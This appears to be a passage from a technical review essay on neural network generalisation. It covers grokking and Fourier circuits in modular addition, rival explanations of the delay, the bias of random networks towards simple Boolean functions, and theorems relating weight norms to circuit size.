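*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the circuit from the equations of training for networks with one hidden layer. At the start, each neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. How fast a frequency grows depends on its current strength and on how well its phase in the neuron's input weights matches its phase in the output weights. The frequency with the best combination of the two grows fastest, and the neuron ends up with only that frequency. The paper proves this for neurons that square their input, starting from small weights, and reports the same pattern in experiments with ReLUs.

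A single neuron of this kind gives a noisy answer. Most of the noise cancels when many neurons have evenly spread phases, but some remains even in the ideal case. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the network still gives the correct answer, 8, but it also produces false signals half as strong for 6 and 10, which are the doubles of the two inputs.

This theory explains why the circuit forms, but most of the experiments behind it trained the network on every pair. In one grokking experiment, He and colleagues trained on only 75% of the pairs modulo 23. The result complicates the idea of two competing circuits, because the memorising network already had a distorted version of the Fourier solution. Its weight norm also kept growing while test loss fell sharply, whereas the weights in Nanda and colleagues' network shrank as the circuit formed. So memorising may sometimes be a noisy form of the general method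 rather than a separate lookup table, and generalising may not need a falling weight norm.

The circle is a special case of a broader pattern. A group is a set of reversible operations that can be combined, such as the moves of a Rubik's Cube. Every finite group has basic building blocks, called irreducible representations, which are small matrices that multiply the way the group's elements combine. For modular addition, these amount to rotations, one for each frequency. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the reverse engineering to other groups. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) then proved that networks with one hidden layer, starting from vanishingly small weights, learn any finite group one building block at a time. The order depends on how strongly each block features in the input encoding.

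Marchetti and colleagues also show that such a network needs on the order of 2ᵏ neurons to combine k elements in a single step, whereas a deeper network can combine neighbouring pairs, then pairs of results, and so on. Eight elements then take only three rounds. Again, the networks trained on all possible sequences, so the theorem concerns which features they learn and in what order, not accuracy on unseen inputs.

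Results on other tasks suggest that modular addition may not be typical. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), grokking became weaker as the number of inputs to add rose from two to five. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that the best early sign of generalisation in addition is that a few frequencies come to dominate, while in multiplication it is that the weights lean towards either sines or cosines.

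### Varying the network and the weight decay

In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 97, using 20% of the pairs as training data, and varied depth, architecture and weight decay. Of these, weight decay mattered most. The table gives their results for plain feedforward networks with four hidden layers, with three runs per setting. The delay is the number of steps between reaching 99% training accuracy and reaching 99% test accuracy.

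| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | none within 400,000 steps |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,000 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,000 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | never fitted the training data |

Most of their other findings also depend on weight decay. The abstract reports that four-layer networks consistently fail to grok, but this was true only of narrow networks with a weight decay of 0.002, which didn't even fit the training data. Wider four-layer networks with lighter decay generalised in all five runs. With the lighter decay, networks with GELU neurons (a smooth variant of ReLU) generalised about four times faster than ReLU networks, but with the heavier decay the GELU networks failed and the ReLU networks didn't.

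Manir and Rupa also say in the abstract that the gap between transformers and feedforward networks largely disappears, with transformers taking only 1.11 times as long. In the body of the paper, they replace this figure with 1.90, using the best weight decay for each architecture. They attribute the earlier figure to a poor setting for the transformer, but the transformer averaged 50,800 steps both times, and only the feedforward network got faster. With five runs each and delays that vary this much, the transformer's disadvantage is uncertain.

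In Manir and Rupa's first example, test accuracy stayed at 19.9% during the long plateau. Guessing among 97 answers would give about 1%, though they describe the plateau as near chance. A network that had memorised the training pairs would be expected to score about 20%, because it adds the two inputs' representations together at the start and so can't distinguish 3 + 5 from 5 + 3, and about 20% of the test pairs are training pairs in reverse order.

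In all three of the finished networks analysed, the number representations were concentrated in a few frequencies. The top five accounted for 98.5% of the representations' strength in the transformer and about 75% in the two feedforward networks. Networks with different designs can therefore reach similar solutions at very different speeds.

### Other explanations of the delay

One rival account attributes the change to the weight norm. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, observed that training loss is low at any norm above a certain level, while test loss is low only within a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can fit its training data at once, but generalises only after weight decay brings its norm into that range. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, text and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks. Manir and Rupa found some support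 in five networks of equal width, which all generalised when their typical weight was between 0.016 and 0.025. With the same weight decay, a GELU network and a ReLU network generalised at similar norms, although the ReLU network took more than three times as long. However, Manir and Rupa ran each design only once, and in the experiment by He and colleagues, generalisation was under way while the norm was still rising.

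Another explanation is that the network moves from fixed to learned features. At first it behaves like a linear model, combining whatever features its random weights happen to provide, and this is enough to fit the training data. Useful features develop later. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, explain what might drive the second stage. They consider a network trained on squared error with weight decay. Let Λ be how strongly small changes to the weights can move the output along some pattern, λ the weight decay in suitable units, and D the number of layers of weights. If the features stay fixed, the share of the pattern that the network fails to reproduce settles at

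Dλ / (Λ + Dλ).

With D = 2 and λ = 0.01, a pattern with Λ = 1 keeps an error of 2%, and one with Λ = 0.02 keeps 50%. The network can still classify every training example correctly, because the right answer only needs the highest score. The remaining error keeps reshaping the features, mostly in favour of patterns the task needs, such as the right frequencies. The features can grow smoothly while test accuracy jumps, because a test answer becomes correct only when the right score overtakes the highest wrong score, and many answers may reach that point at about the same time.

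The theory predicts that the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay. Pracher and colleagues found this pattern in a grid of 7,560 small networks and a second grid of 1,890 transformers. It also fits the table above: weight decay times delay stays between about 19 and 25 while the weight decay varies by a factor of 20. (Manir and Rupa's transformers do not follow the rule, since their delays show no clear trend above a weight decay of 0.5.)

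Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that this timing does not show that features changed, because linear models with fixed features follow the same law. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method with no layers or neurons. They also produced it on arithmetic data by adding irrelevant input dimensions. A delay alone is therefore not evidence that a circuit has formed. Pracher and colleagues' better evidence comes from measuring one network directly, where wave-like patterns kept sharpening after training accuracy had levelled off.

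Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, doubt that transformers go through a fixed-feature stage. Earlier experiments had multiplied a network's output by a constant to control how far it relies on fixed features, and adjusted the learning rate to compensate. Singh and colleagues show that with cross-entropy loss and AdamW, an optimiser that rescales its own steps, this adjustment changes both the effective step size and the weight decay. When they kept the learning rate constant, larger multipliers led to faster generalisation, reversing the earlier trend. Their transformers' features changed throughout training. Their results and those of Pracher and colleagues may both be right, since the two groups used different losses and optimisers.

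Singh and colleagues instead explain the delay by how well the architecture suits the task. They inserted layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's input to a standard size, at different points in a transformer. Placing it before the hidden neurons sped up generalisation the most, apparently because the neurons could no longer memorise by relying on the size of their input. When it was placed only on the signals that decide where attention goes, the network did not generalise within 10,000 epochs. Similarly, Power and colleagues had found that operations where the order of the inputs doesn't matter tended to need less data, perhaps because a transformer can easily ignore order. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) modifies transformers so that they either have a restricted geometry or must treat the two inputs alike, and predicts that they will skip the long memorising phase.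 The researchers also trained on multiplication to see whether the speed-up carried over.

Numerical effects are another possibility. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the right logit leads the others by 20 or so, the computed loss on an example is therefore zero, and training stops pushing that logit up. Weight decay could help partly by keeping logits out of this range. Pracher and colleagues list such effects among the known mechanisms, along with late instabilities in optimisers like AdamW. Grokking requires neither. Pracher and colleagues' feedforward networks grokked with squared error, which doesn't use softmax probabilities, and most of Varma and colleagues' runs grokked without the instabilities.

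Several of these accounts are compatible. The features may change because of leftover error, at a speed set by the architecture, towards a solution that weight decay favours because it needs smaller weights. The result that best distinguishes between the accounts is ungrokking, in which a network loses a general solution when it has less data. A one-way move from fixed to learned features doesn't predict this loss, or that the data threshold for it doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, but the efficiency account predicted both.

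### Does the circuit cause generalisation?

The finished network uses the key frequencies to compute its answers, at least for modular addition. Removing those frequencies from the outputs ruins the answers, and removing everything else improves them. However, deleting frequencies from the outputs would damage any method of producing them. Replacing 433 neurons with formulas was a stronger test, and the network continued to work.

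It is less certain that the circuit's growth causes the jump in accuracy during training. The restricted loss falls first, but weight decay could be strengthening the circuit and weakening the memorised answers separately. Nanda and colleagues' timeline also puts the jump in the period when the memorised answers fade. Settling this would require intervening during training. Blocking the five key frequencies isn't enough, because networks with other starting weights succeed with different ones, so the experimenter would have to block every frequency and check that the network can still fit its training data. The experimenter could also strengthen the circuit early, since the theory of Pracher and colleagues predicts that a head start for the right pattern shortens the delay. A fair test would compare this with an equally large boost to an irrelevant pattern, and keep the weight norm, learning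 rate and weight decay the same.

No one has isolated efficiency as the reason that training ends with this circuit. Varma and colleagues changed the amount of data and the labels, but both changes affect more than how efficiently a network can memorise. They varied that efficiency alone only in their simulation. Researchers could test the explanation in real networks by comparing runs that start from different random weights. If efficiency decides the outcome, runs that find an inefficient general circuit should need more data before training favours it over memorising, and researchers could predict how much data each run needs from the measured efficiency of its circuits.

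Changing a network's architecture so that it can't memorise tests whether memorising delays generalisation. If the changed network generalises straight away, memorising was probably causing the delay. But the change may also have made the Fourier circuit easier to learn, or allowed a different general method, so researchers would still need to look inside the network and repeat the ablations.

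## Are networks biased towards simple logical functions before training?

If most settings of a network's weights compute simple functions, then any training method that stops at a typical setting among those that fit the data will usually end up with a simple function, even without weight decay. Experiments on small networks support this premise, but "simple" in these experiments often means something other than having a small circuit.

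### Drawing random networks

Researchers measure the prior over functions by drawing all the weights at random, running the network on every possible input, recording the labels, and repeating. Seven true/false variables give 128 possible inputs, so each function is a string of 128 bits, one label per input. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The prior probability P(f) of a function f is the probability that a random draw of the weights produces its string.

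Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved an exact result for the perceptron, a single neuron that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. Suppose that it adds no constant and that its weights are, for example, independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero. Then the chance that exactly t of the 2ⁿ inputs get the label 1 is 2⁻ⁿ, for every t below 2ⁿ. (The input with only zeros always gets the label 0, so t can't equal 2ⁿ.)

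One can check this by hand for two-bit inputs. Both weights are negative a quarter of the time, and then no input gets a 1. Both are positive another quarter of the time, and then 01, 10 and 11 all get a 1. In the remaining half, the signs differ, and the input that switches on only the positive weight gets a 1. The input 11 also gets a 1 if the positive weight is larger in magnitude, which happens in half of these cases. So t, the number of inputs that get a 1, is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/4 each.

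For seven inputs, every t from 0 to 127 has probability 1/128. Only the function that always outputs 0 has t = 0, so it has probability 1/128. If all functions were equally likely, its probability would be 1/2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Much of this difference arises because the perceptron without a constant can compute only about 350 million of the 2¹²⁸ functions. Even among those it can compute, the all-zero function is about 2.7 million times as likely as the average.

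The theorem is about the balance between 0s and 1s, which is only loosely related to complexity. A function with few 1s has a short lookup table and therefore a fairly small circuit, but a balanced function can be simple too. For example, copying the last input gives the string 0101…, which has 64 ones. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues found that this string came up much more often than the average balanced function. They also proved that adding layers to very wide ReLU networks strengthens the bias towards unbalanced functions.

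Random logic gates have a similar bias. *Why AI works* studies layers of randomly chosen logical functions, each of which takes its inputs from the layer below. In the smallest case, a function f combines the outputs of g₁ and g₂, which both read the same two bits. Each of the three can be any of the 16 functions of two bits, so there are 16³ = 4,096 combinations but only 16 possible results. Counting them gives:

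| Resulting function | Combinations that produce it |
|---|---|
| Always 0, or always 1 | 680 each |
| AND, OR and the six others with one or three 1s | 216 each |
| XOR, copying an input, and the three others with two 1s | 168 each |

With no bias, each function would have 256. The paper describes the bias as one towards simple logic and reports that it grows with depth, but at this depth the bias is only towards unbalanced labels. Copying an input and XOR are equally likely here, although copying takes no gates and XOR takes several.

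### How strong does the bias have to be?

For larger networks there is no exact formula. Experiments instead support an upper bound of the form

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and the constants a and b don't depend on f.

The value of a determines whether the bias towards simple functions is strong enough to outweigh the much larger number of complex ones. There are roughly 2ᴷ functions of complexity K, each with a probability of about 2⁻ᵃᴷ. If a is 1, a random network is about as likely to compute a function of complexity 100 as one of complexity 20. If a is 0.8, the functions of complexity 100 are together 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) times as likely as those of complexity 20, even though each one is much less likely than a simpler one.

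No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so researchers estimate it with a method related to file compression. A program reads the function's string from left to right and counts the new patterns needed to build the string, then does the same from right to left. The estimate, K, is the average of the two counts times the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. For a 128-bit string, that logarithm is 7. The string 0101… takes three patterns in either direction, so its K is 21. The all-zero and all-one strings have a K of 7 by definition.

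*Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard's doctoral thesis (2025), gives another description of how strong the bias must be. If functions are ranked from most to least likely, their probability in many kinds of network is roughly proportional to 1/rank, a pattern called Zipf's law. With seven inputs, the most likely function would have a probability of about 1.1%, and the hundredth about 0.011%. Mingard argues that this is close to the best possible compromise, because if probabilities fall more slowly, some error on new inputs is unavoidable, and if they fall faster, the network can't learn many of the functions it might need to.

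### Turning the bias down

Finding this bias in networks doesn't show that it makes them accurate. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, therefore looked for a way to weaken the bias without changing the architecture. Their networks have seven inputs and ten layers of 40 neurons. The neurons apply tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, instead of ReLU.

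In such networks, the spread of the initial weights, σ, has a large effect on the bias towards simple functions. When σ is small, the network is in the ordered regime, where signals from different inputs grow more alike from layer to layer. When σ is large, it is in the chaotic regime, where even similar inputs produce increasingly different signals. For very deep networks without added constants, the border is at σ = 1. In the extreme chaotic limit, the labels of different inputs become independent coin flips, so all functions are equally likely and the bias disappears.

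Mingard, Rees and colleagues drew 100 million random networks for each setting. At σ = 1, the total probability was spread almost evenly over levels of complexity, as expected when a is about 1. At σ = 8, they estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but there are so many more complex functions that nearly all the random networks computed one of those.

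They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks classified every training input correctly. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit those 64 labels, and picking one at random gives chance accuracy on the other 64 inputs. When the correct function was simple, the networks with σ = 1 did much better than those with σ = 8. The σ = 1 networks typically learned functions simpler than the correct one, while the σ = 8 networks learned more complex ones. The advantage shrank as the correct function became more complex, and on very complex functions both did badly.

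### Predicting what training finds

If training picked among the functions that fit the training data in proportion to their prior probability, one could predict the outcome without training a network. A function that is wrong on one of the 128 inputs has an even chance of fitting 64 randomly chosen examples, because its mistake is equally likely to be among those 64 or the other 64. For a function that is wrong on ten inputs, the chance is about 1 in 1,500. Multiplying this chance by the function's prior probability gives its predicted share.

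There are too many functions to do this one by one, so Mingard, Rees and colleagues grouped them by complexity. For each level of complexity K, they took the five functions with the fewest errors that they could find, averaged their chances of fitting the data, and multiplied the average by the total prior probability of all functions at that level. They compared this prediction with the complexities of the functions that 1,000 trained networks had learned.

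The predictions were close. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, averaged 0.27 and 0.28 between prediction and training for the two kinds of network, compared with 2.26 between the trained networks with σ = 1 and those with σ = 8. A reviewer had asked for a statistical test to show that the predicted and trained distributions did not differ significantly. According to Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information*, the means were very unlikely to be equal in all but two comparisons. With so many trained networks, even small differences become significant, so the prediction is best seen as a good approximation.

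The prediction is also limited. It gives the complexity of the learned function but doesn't identify the function, and calculating it requires the correct labels for all 128 inputs. Changing σ also changes both the prior and the starting point of training. A network with σ = 8 starts out computing a complex function, and training may stop at the nearest function that fits the training data. Separate evidence is needed to tell whether gradient descent samples from the prior or only gives similar results here.

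A result in the supplement shows that the prior alone doesn't determine how well a network generalises. In ReLU networks, the prior barely changes with σ, so accuracy shouldn't change much either. This held for networks trained with cross-entropy loss, but with squared error, larger initial weights led to worse accuracy on new inputs. The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy to smaller margins, which depend on how training proceeds from its starting point.

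### Is a network with seven inputs too small?

In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer called the setting "extremely unrealistic" because nobody uses networks with seven true/false inputs, and suggested limiting the title's claim to networks of that size. The reviewer still objected after reading the authors' first reply.

The authors compared their networks to the Ising model, a simplified model of magnets that physicists use because it keeps the phenomenon they want to explain. Their network can compute all 2¹²⁸ functions and can easily overfit, so even at this size there is a puzzle about why it usually doesn't. They also pointed to calculations for infinitely wide networks, which gave similar results, and later added an experiment with 128 inputs. In that experiment, networks with σ = 1 or 2 learned to copy the first input, but none learned a random function.

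This is a reasonable defence of studying small networks, but the larger experiment tests less than the small one. With 128 inputs, a function's string would have 2¹²⁸ bits, so nobody can list the functions, measure their complexity this way or estimate the prior. The experiment shows that larger networks also learn simple functions more easily, which almost any theory of generalisation would predict.

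The experiments on images have the same gap. On MNIST and CIFAR10, increasing the depth and the size of the initial weights reduced test accuracy and made randomly initialised networks compute more complex functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues estimated complexity from how often a small change to an image changed the label the network gave it. They could not calculate the predicted outcome of training for these networks, and that prediction was the strongest part of the seven-input study.

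Another reviewer asked what the work added to existing theory, which can already be used to calculate the error of very wide networks on new data. That theory breaks the correct function into patterns that are easy or hard for the network to learn, and predicts good accuracy when the easy patterns are enough to represent the function. The authors replied that this doesn't explain why the easy patterns suit real tasks. The reviewer accepted the reply and recommended publication. But a bias towards simple functions doesn't fully answer that question either, because it doesn't explain why the correct functions in real tasks are simple.

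### Networks that are DNF formulas

A compression program does not take into account how a network computes its answer. In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) designed a network whose complexity can be read from its weights, because each setting of the weights corresponds to one DNF formula.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and the weights into that layer can only be −1, 0 or 1. A weight of 1 means that the neuron's AND includes the input, −1 that it includes the input's negation, and 0 that it ignores it. The constant added to each neuron is 1 minus the number of its weights equal to 1. For example:

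- x₁ AND x₂ has the weights (1, 1, 0) and the constant −1, so the neuron computes R(x₁ + x₂ − 1).
- x₁ AND NOT x₃ has the weights (1, 0, −1) and the constant 0, so the neuron computes R(x₁ − x₃).

Each neuron outputs 1 when its AND is true and 0 otherwise. The output neuron acts as an OR, and an extra switch can negate the final answer. Together, the two neurons above compute x₁ AND (x₂ OR NOT x₃).

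The length of a DNF formula is the number of variables it mentions, counting repeats, so this one has length 4. Each mention corresponds to one non-zero weight, whose square is 1, so the squared norm of the first layer equals the length of the formula. The smallest squared norm with which the network can compute a function is therefore the length of the function's shortest DNF formula. The match is exact because the researchers designed the network that way, and the norm of an ordinary network may not measure the length of a formula.

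Before training, these networks are strongly biased towards simple functions. In 100 million random networks with four inputs, constant functions were the most common, and functions with short formulas were generally far more common than those with long ones. Mingard also proves that random networks almost always compute a constant function when the number of inputs is large. The bias comes largely from taking the OR of too many random conditions. With seven inputs and 128 hidden neurons, the size used in the training experiments, each random AND is true for about 6% of inputs, so at least one of the 128 is true for almost any input. A short calculation shows that at least 94% of such networks give every input the same label.

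Gradient descent needs weights that can change gradually, so the researchers trained the network with a Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It proposes random changes to the weights, accepts all those that don't increase the error, and rejects almost all those that do. In the long run, this amounts to drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit the training data. The results therefore show what the prior can achieve without gradient descent.

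The networks did well on new inputs only when the correct function had a short formula. Parity functions show this most clearly because their shortest formulas grow quickly with the number of variables they depend on. The algorithm eventually learned the parity of up to four of the seven variables (formula length 32 for four), but never did better than chance on six or seven (lengths 192 and 448).

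Weight decay penalises each non-zero weight, so here it directly penalises longer formulas. For the parity of four inputs, test accuracy reached 89% without weight decay and 100% with it. The network with weight decay found the shortest formula, an OR of eight ANDs. On parities of up to four inputs, the network with weight decay did nearly as well as an exhaustive search for the shortest formula that fits the data. For longer formulas, weight decay no longer made up for their low prior probability.

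The thesis predicts that weight decay of strength λ multiplies a function's probability by e^(−λK), where K is now the length of the shortest formula. Taken literally, the λ = 0.01 used in the experiments makes each additional non-zero weight only 1% less likely, which is too little to explain the sharp fall in weight norm. The algorithm probably scales the penalty up, in which case the experiments show the effect of strong weight decay.

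The parity of seven inputs has a long DNF formula, but a chain of only 24 gates can compute it. The networks' failure to learn parity is therefore evidence of a bias towards short DNF formulas, not towards small circuits in general. A network with one hidden layer of ANDs cannot implement the chain.

There is some evidence that gradient descent also finds short DNF formulas. Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022), in *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*, trained networks with continuous weights on formulas in which no variable appears twice. The networks converged to compact solutions whose neurons matched the individual ANDs in the formula, although many other solutions fit the training data equally well.

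### Simple by which measure?

Estimates of complexity don't always agree with each other or with the prior. In the seven-input study, the compression estimate overstated the highest complexities, giving some 128-bit strings a value of up to 179, although writing out the string takes only 128 bits. Mingard, Rees and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other measures, the balance of 0s and 1s and the length of the shortest normal-form formula. With each measure, the σ = 8 networks were much closer to random functions than the σ = 1 networks were. The main result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of the compression program, but none of the three measures is the size of the smallest circuit.

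P(f) is also only bounded from above, so a simple function can still be very unlikely. In one example from the supplement, a function of five inputs has as its output the string 1001 repeated eight times. This is the rule "the last two inputs are equal", which takes only a few gates, yet it never appeared in 100 million random networks. Networks trained on 16 of the 32 inputs generalised poorly on it. With seven inputs and 100 training examples, networks learned the same rule well, so enough data can make up for a low prior probability.

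Even a perfect preference for simple functions wouldn't help on every task. Averaged over all possible functions, every learning method is right on half of the unseen inputs, so a method that does better on simple functions must do worse on others. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for practical tasks where the bias does harm. They had found in 2024 that the bias of typical networks depends heavily on ReLUs, so they let an algorithm design the activation function (the curve each neuron applies to its weighted sum) for each dataset. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed curve, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on held-out data.

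For image classification, the best curves looked much like ReLU or its smooth variant GELU, and accuracy barely improved. On other tasks, irregular or wavy curves did better:

- When networks had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, the new curves clearly improved accuracy.
- On 16 datasets of tables, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the new curves closed the gap.
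- When each image combined an MNIST digit with a CIFAR10 picture and either one revealed the label, ReLU networks relied on the digit and ignored the picture. With another curve, they made more use of the picture.
- On addition with wrap-around, networks with the new curves generalised about ten times faster and hardly grokked at all.

Teney and colleagues measured complexity by how much a network's output rises and falls along a straight line between two training inputs. On the tasks where the new curves helped most, the better networks tended to compute more complex functions by this measure. This is a correlation, and the algorithm chose the curves for their accuracy, so they may also have helped in ways other than raising complexity. On one image dataset, ReLU networks and networks with new curves had different accuracy at the same complexity.

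These results show that a bias towards smooth, slowly varying functions is not always useful. They are weaker evidence against the idea that networks generalise by finding short rules. Addition with wrap-around is a very short rule, but Teney and colleagues' measure counts it as complex because its output jumps up and down as the inputs change. The curve their algorithm designed for this task resembles a sine wave, and the rule is easy to express using sine waves.

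## Is a small weight norm the same as a small circuit?

Weight decay favours small weights, which isn't obviously the same as favouring simple functions. The two coincide in the networks that Mingard, Seier and colleagues designed as DNF formulas, where the squared norm equals the length of the formula. Two recent theorems give looser versions of this relationship for more realistic networks, one relating a norm to circuit size and the other to program length. Both theorems concern the best possible weights, which training may not find.

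### Circuit size for real-valued functions

A logic circuit works on bits, so it can only approximate a real-valued function. Jacot's C(f, ε) is the size of the smallest circuit that approximates f to within a root-mean-square error of ε. This size is at most a constant times ε^(−γ), where the rate γ describes how fast it grows as ε shrinks. Halving ε therefore multiplies this bound by 2^γ.

Adding two numbers takes a few gates per binary digit, and each extra digit halves the error, so for addition γ can be as close to zero as we like. By contrast, with grid spacing ε, a lookup table for a function with limited slope and d inputs between 0 and 1 needs about ε^(−d) entries, so γ is about d. For a CIFAR10 image, d is 3,072. If γ is far below d, the function has some structure that a circuit can use.

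A lower γ also means faster learning. If a learner picks the smallest circuit that fits N examples, its squared error on new data falls at least as fast as N^(−2/(2+γ)), ignoring logarithms. Jacot applies this formula to language models, using an exponent of 0.095 from measurements by Kaplan and colleagues (2020). Solving 2/(2+γ) = 0.095 gives γ ≈ 19, although the paper says 18. This mistake doesn't affect the argument, which only requires γ to be above 2. But the inference is still shaky, because the formula is for squared error, while language models minimise cross-entropy. The formula also gives only an upper bound on the error, so slow improvement may mean that the learner is inefficient, not that language needs huge circuits.

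### Why the rate 2 matters

A set of functions is convex if it contains every average of its members. Jacot proves that when γ is above 2, the set of functions with C(f, ε) ≤ (c/ε)^γ for every ε is convex up to a constant. This means that an average of any number of its members satisfies the same bound with a larger c, and the increase depends only on γ.

This is surprising because the obvious circuit for an average of m functions contains m separate circuits. Random sampling removes the dependence on m. The average of n randomly chosen functions differs from the full average by about 1/√n, so about 1/ε² functions are enough for an error of ε. But if each one needs a circuit of size ε^(−γ) to be accurate, the total size is ε^(−γ−2), which is larger than for a single function.

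The proof gets rid of the extra factor with multilevel Monte Carlo. This technique splits each function into a crude approximation and a series of ever smaller corrections. The small corrections need expensive circuits, but because they are small, a few samples are enough to estimate their average. Only the cheap, crude parts need many samples. For a target error of 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, the approximate costs at three of the levels are:

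| Accuracy of the level | Samples | Total gates if γ = 4 | Total gates if γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2²⁰ | 2²⁰ | 2²⁰ |
| 1/32 | 2¹⁰ | 2³⁰ | 2¹⁵ |
| 1/1,024 | 1 | 2⁴⁰ | 2¹⁰ |

With γ = 4, a single function takes 2⁴⁰ gates, so averaging adds almost no gates by comparison. With γ = 1, a single function takes only 2¹⁰ gates, and the crude levels of the average take a thousand times as many. At γ = 2, every level takes the same number of gates, and Jacot calls the range γ > 2 "harder than Monte Carlo". The finished circuit is deterministic. It uses one fixed choice of samples with a small error, which must exist because a random choice has a small error on average.

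However, the constant can be large. At γ = 19, the proof allows the circuit for the average to be about 4 billion times as large as (c/ε)^γ.

Convexity is attractive because in a convex problem, a series of small improvements can't get stuck short of the best solution. A neural network's weights can be improved in small steps, whereas a circuit can't, because a gate is either there or not. The next step is therefore to find a norm on the weights that corresponds to circuit size.

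### A norm that measures how much one can prune

Jacot works with residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. The idea behind the norm is that if deleting most of a network's weights doesn't change its output much, a small circuit can compute approximately the same function.

Suppose we delete weights at random and enlarge the survivors so that the network stays the same on average. For weight i, let aᵢ be its absolute value times its influence, meaning how much the output changes (in root mean square) per unit change in the weight. If we keep the weight with a probability of about λᵢ, this adds about aᵢ²/λᵢ to the squared error. The cheapest way to stay within a total error of ε is to make λᵢ proportional to aᵢ, and the number of surviving weights is then at most about

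(R_lin / ε)², where R_lin = a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …

A network with a million weights, each with aᵢ = 0.00001, has R_lin = 10 and needs only about 10,000 of those weights for an error of 0.1. A network with ten million weights, each with aᵢ = 0.000001, also has R_lin = 10 and needs about 10,000 weights for the same error. The measure therefore doesn't depend directly on the size of the network.

R_lin differs from the sum of squared weights, which weight decay penalises. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the sum of squares but not the function or R_lin. R_lin also adds contributions across layers instead of multiplying them. The product of spectral norms was about a million for the earlier twenty-layer network whose layers cancel out. Its R_lin is only 40 if the inputs have a typical size of 1, because each of its 40 non-zero weights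 contributes the size of one input.

However, this derivation is only a heuristic, because it assumes that the output responds in proportion to changes in the weights. That is reasonable for small changes but not for deletions. Jacot's theorem therefore uses a more conservative measure, R, which replaces the average influence with a worst case based on the largest signal that can reach a weight and the most that the later layers can magnify a change.

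### From network to circuit and back

Let ω describe how fast R must grow as we demand more accuracy: approximating f to within ε takes a network with R of about ε^(1−ω). Write M(γ) for the smallest c in the bound C(f, ε) ≤ (c/ε)^γ, R(ω) for the corresponding constant for networks, and H(α) for a measure of roughness explained below. The main theorem is that for every ω above 1 and every small positive δ,

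M(2ω + δ) + H(1/ω) ≲ R(ω) ≲ M*(ω − δ) + H(1/(ω − δ)),

where ≲ ignores constants that depend on the rates and on the number of inputs and outputs. M* is a stricter version of M, based on the largest error instead of the average one, and it charges extra for deep circuits. With 100 equal layers, a circuit counts as ten times its number of gates. (The paper limits this factor to the cube root of the number of layers, but equal layers already reach the square root.)

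The left-hand inequality turns a network into a circuit by pruning. If R is about ε^(1−ω), about (ε^(1−ω)/ε)² = ε^(−2ω) weights survive, which explains the 2ω. In the formal proof, Jacot bounds the circuit for a single neuron, uses the convexity result to add up the neurons in a layer, and then tracks how each layer's error affects the output.

The right-hand inequality turns circuits into a network:

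1. Write "true" as 1 and "false" as −1. AND then becomes the minimum of two numbers, OR the maximum and NOT a change of sign. A few ReLU neurons can compute each of these, for example max(a, b) = a + R(b − a), where R is the ReLU. A minimum or maximum passes on just one of its inputs, so errors don't grow from layer to layer.
2. Real inputs are not bits, so the network places a grid over them. For a given input, it runs the circuit at the surrounding grid points and takes a weighted average of the results.
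3. The network adds up a crude version of the function and finer and finer corrections. The correction of size 2⁻ᵏ needs a circuit of about 2^(γk) gates, so it contributes about 2^((γ−1)k) to R. The finest correction dominates the sum, which gives R ≈ ε^(1−γ), and so ω = γ.

The second step works only if the function changes little between neighbouring grid points, which is why the Hölder norm H(α) is needed. H(α) is the smallest c such that any two inputs at distance r have outputs within c·r^α of each other. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold takes very few gates, but its Hölder norm is infinite. ReLU networks are continuous, so their worst error near the jump is at least ½. A true/false label jumps in this way, so the theorem applies to the score behind the label, not to the label itself.

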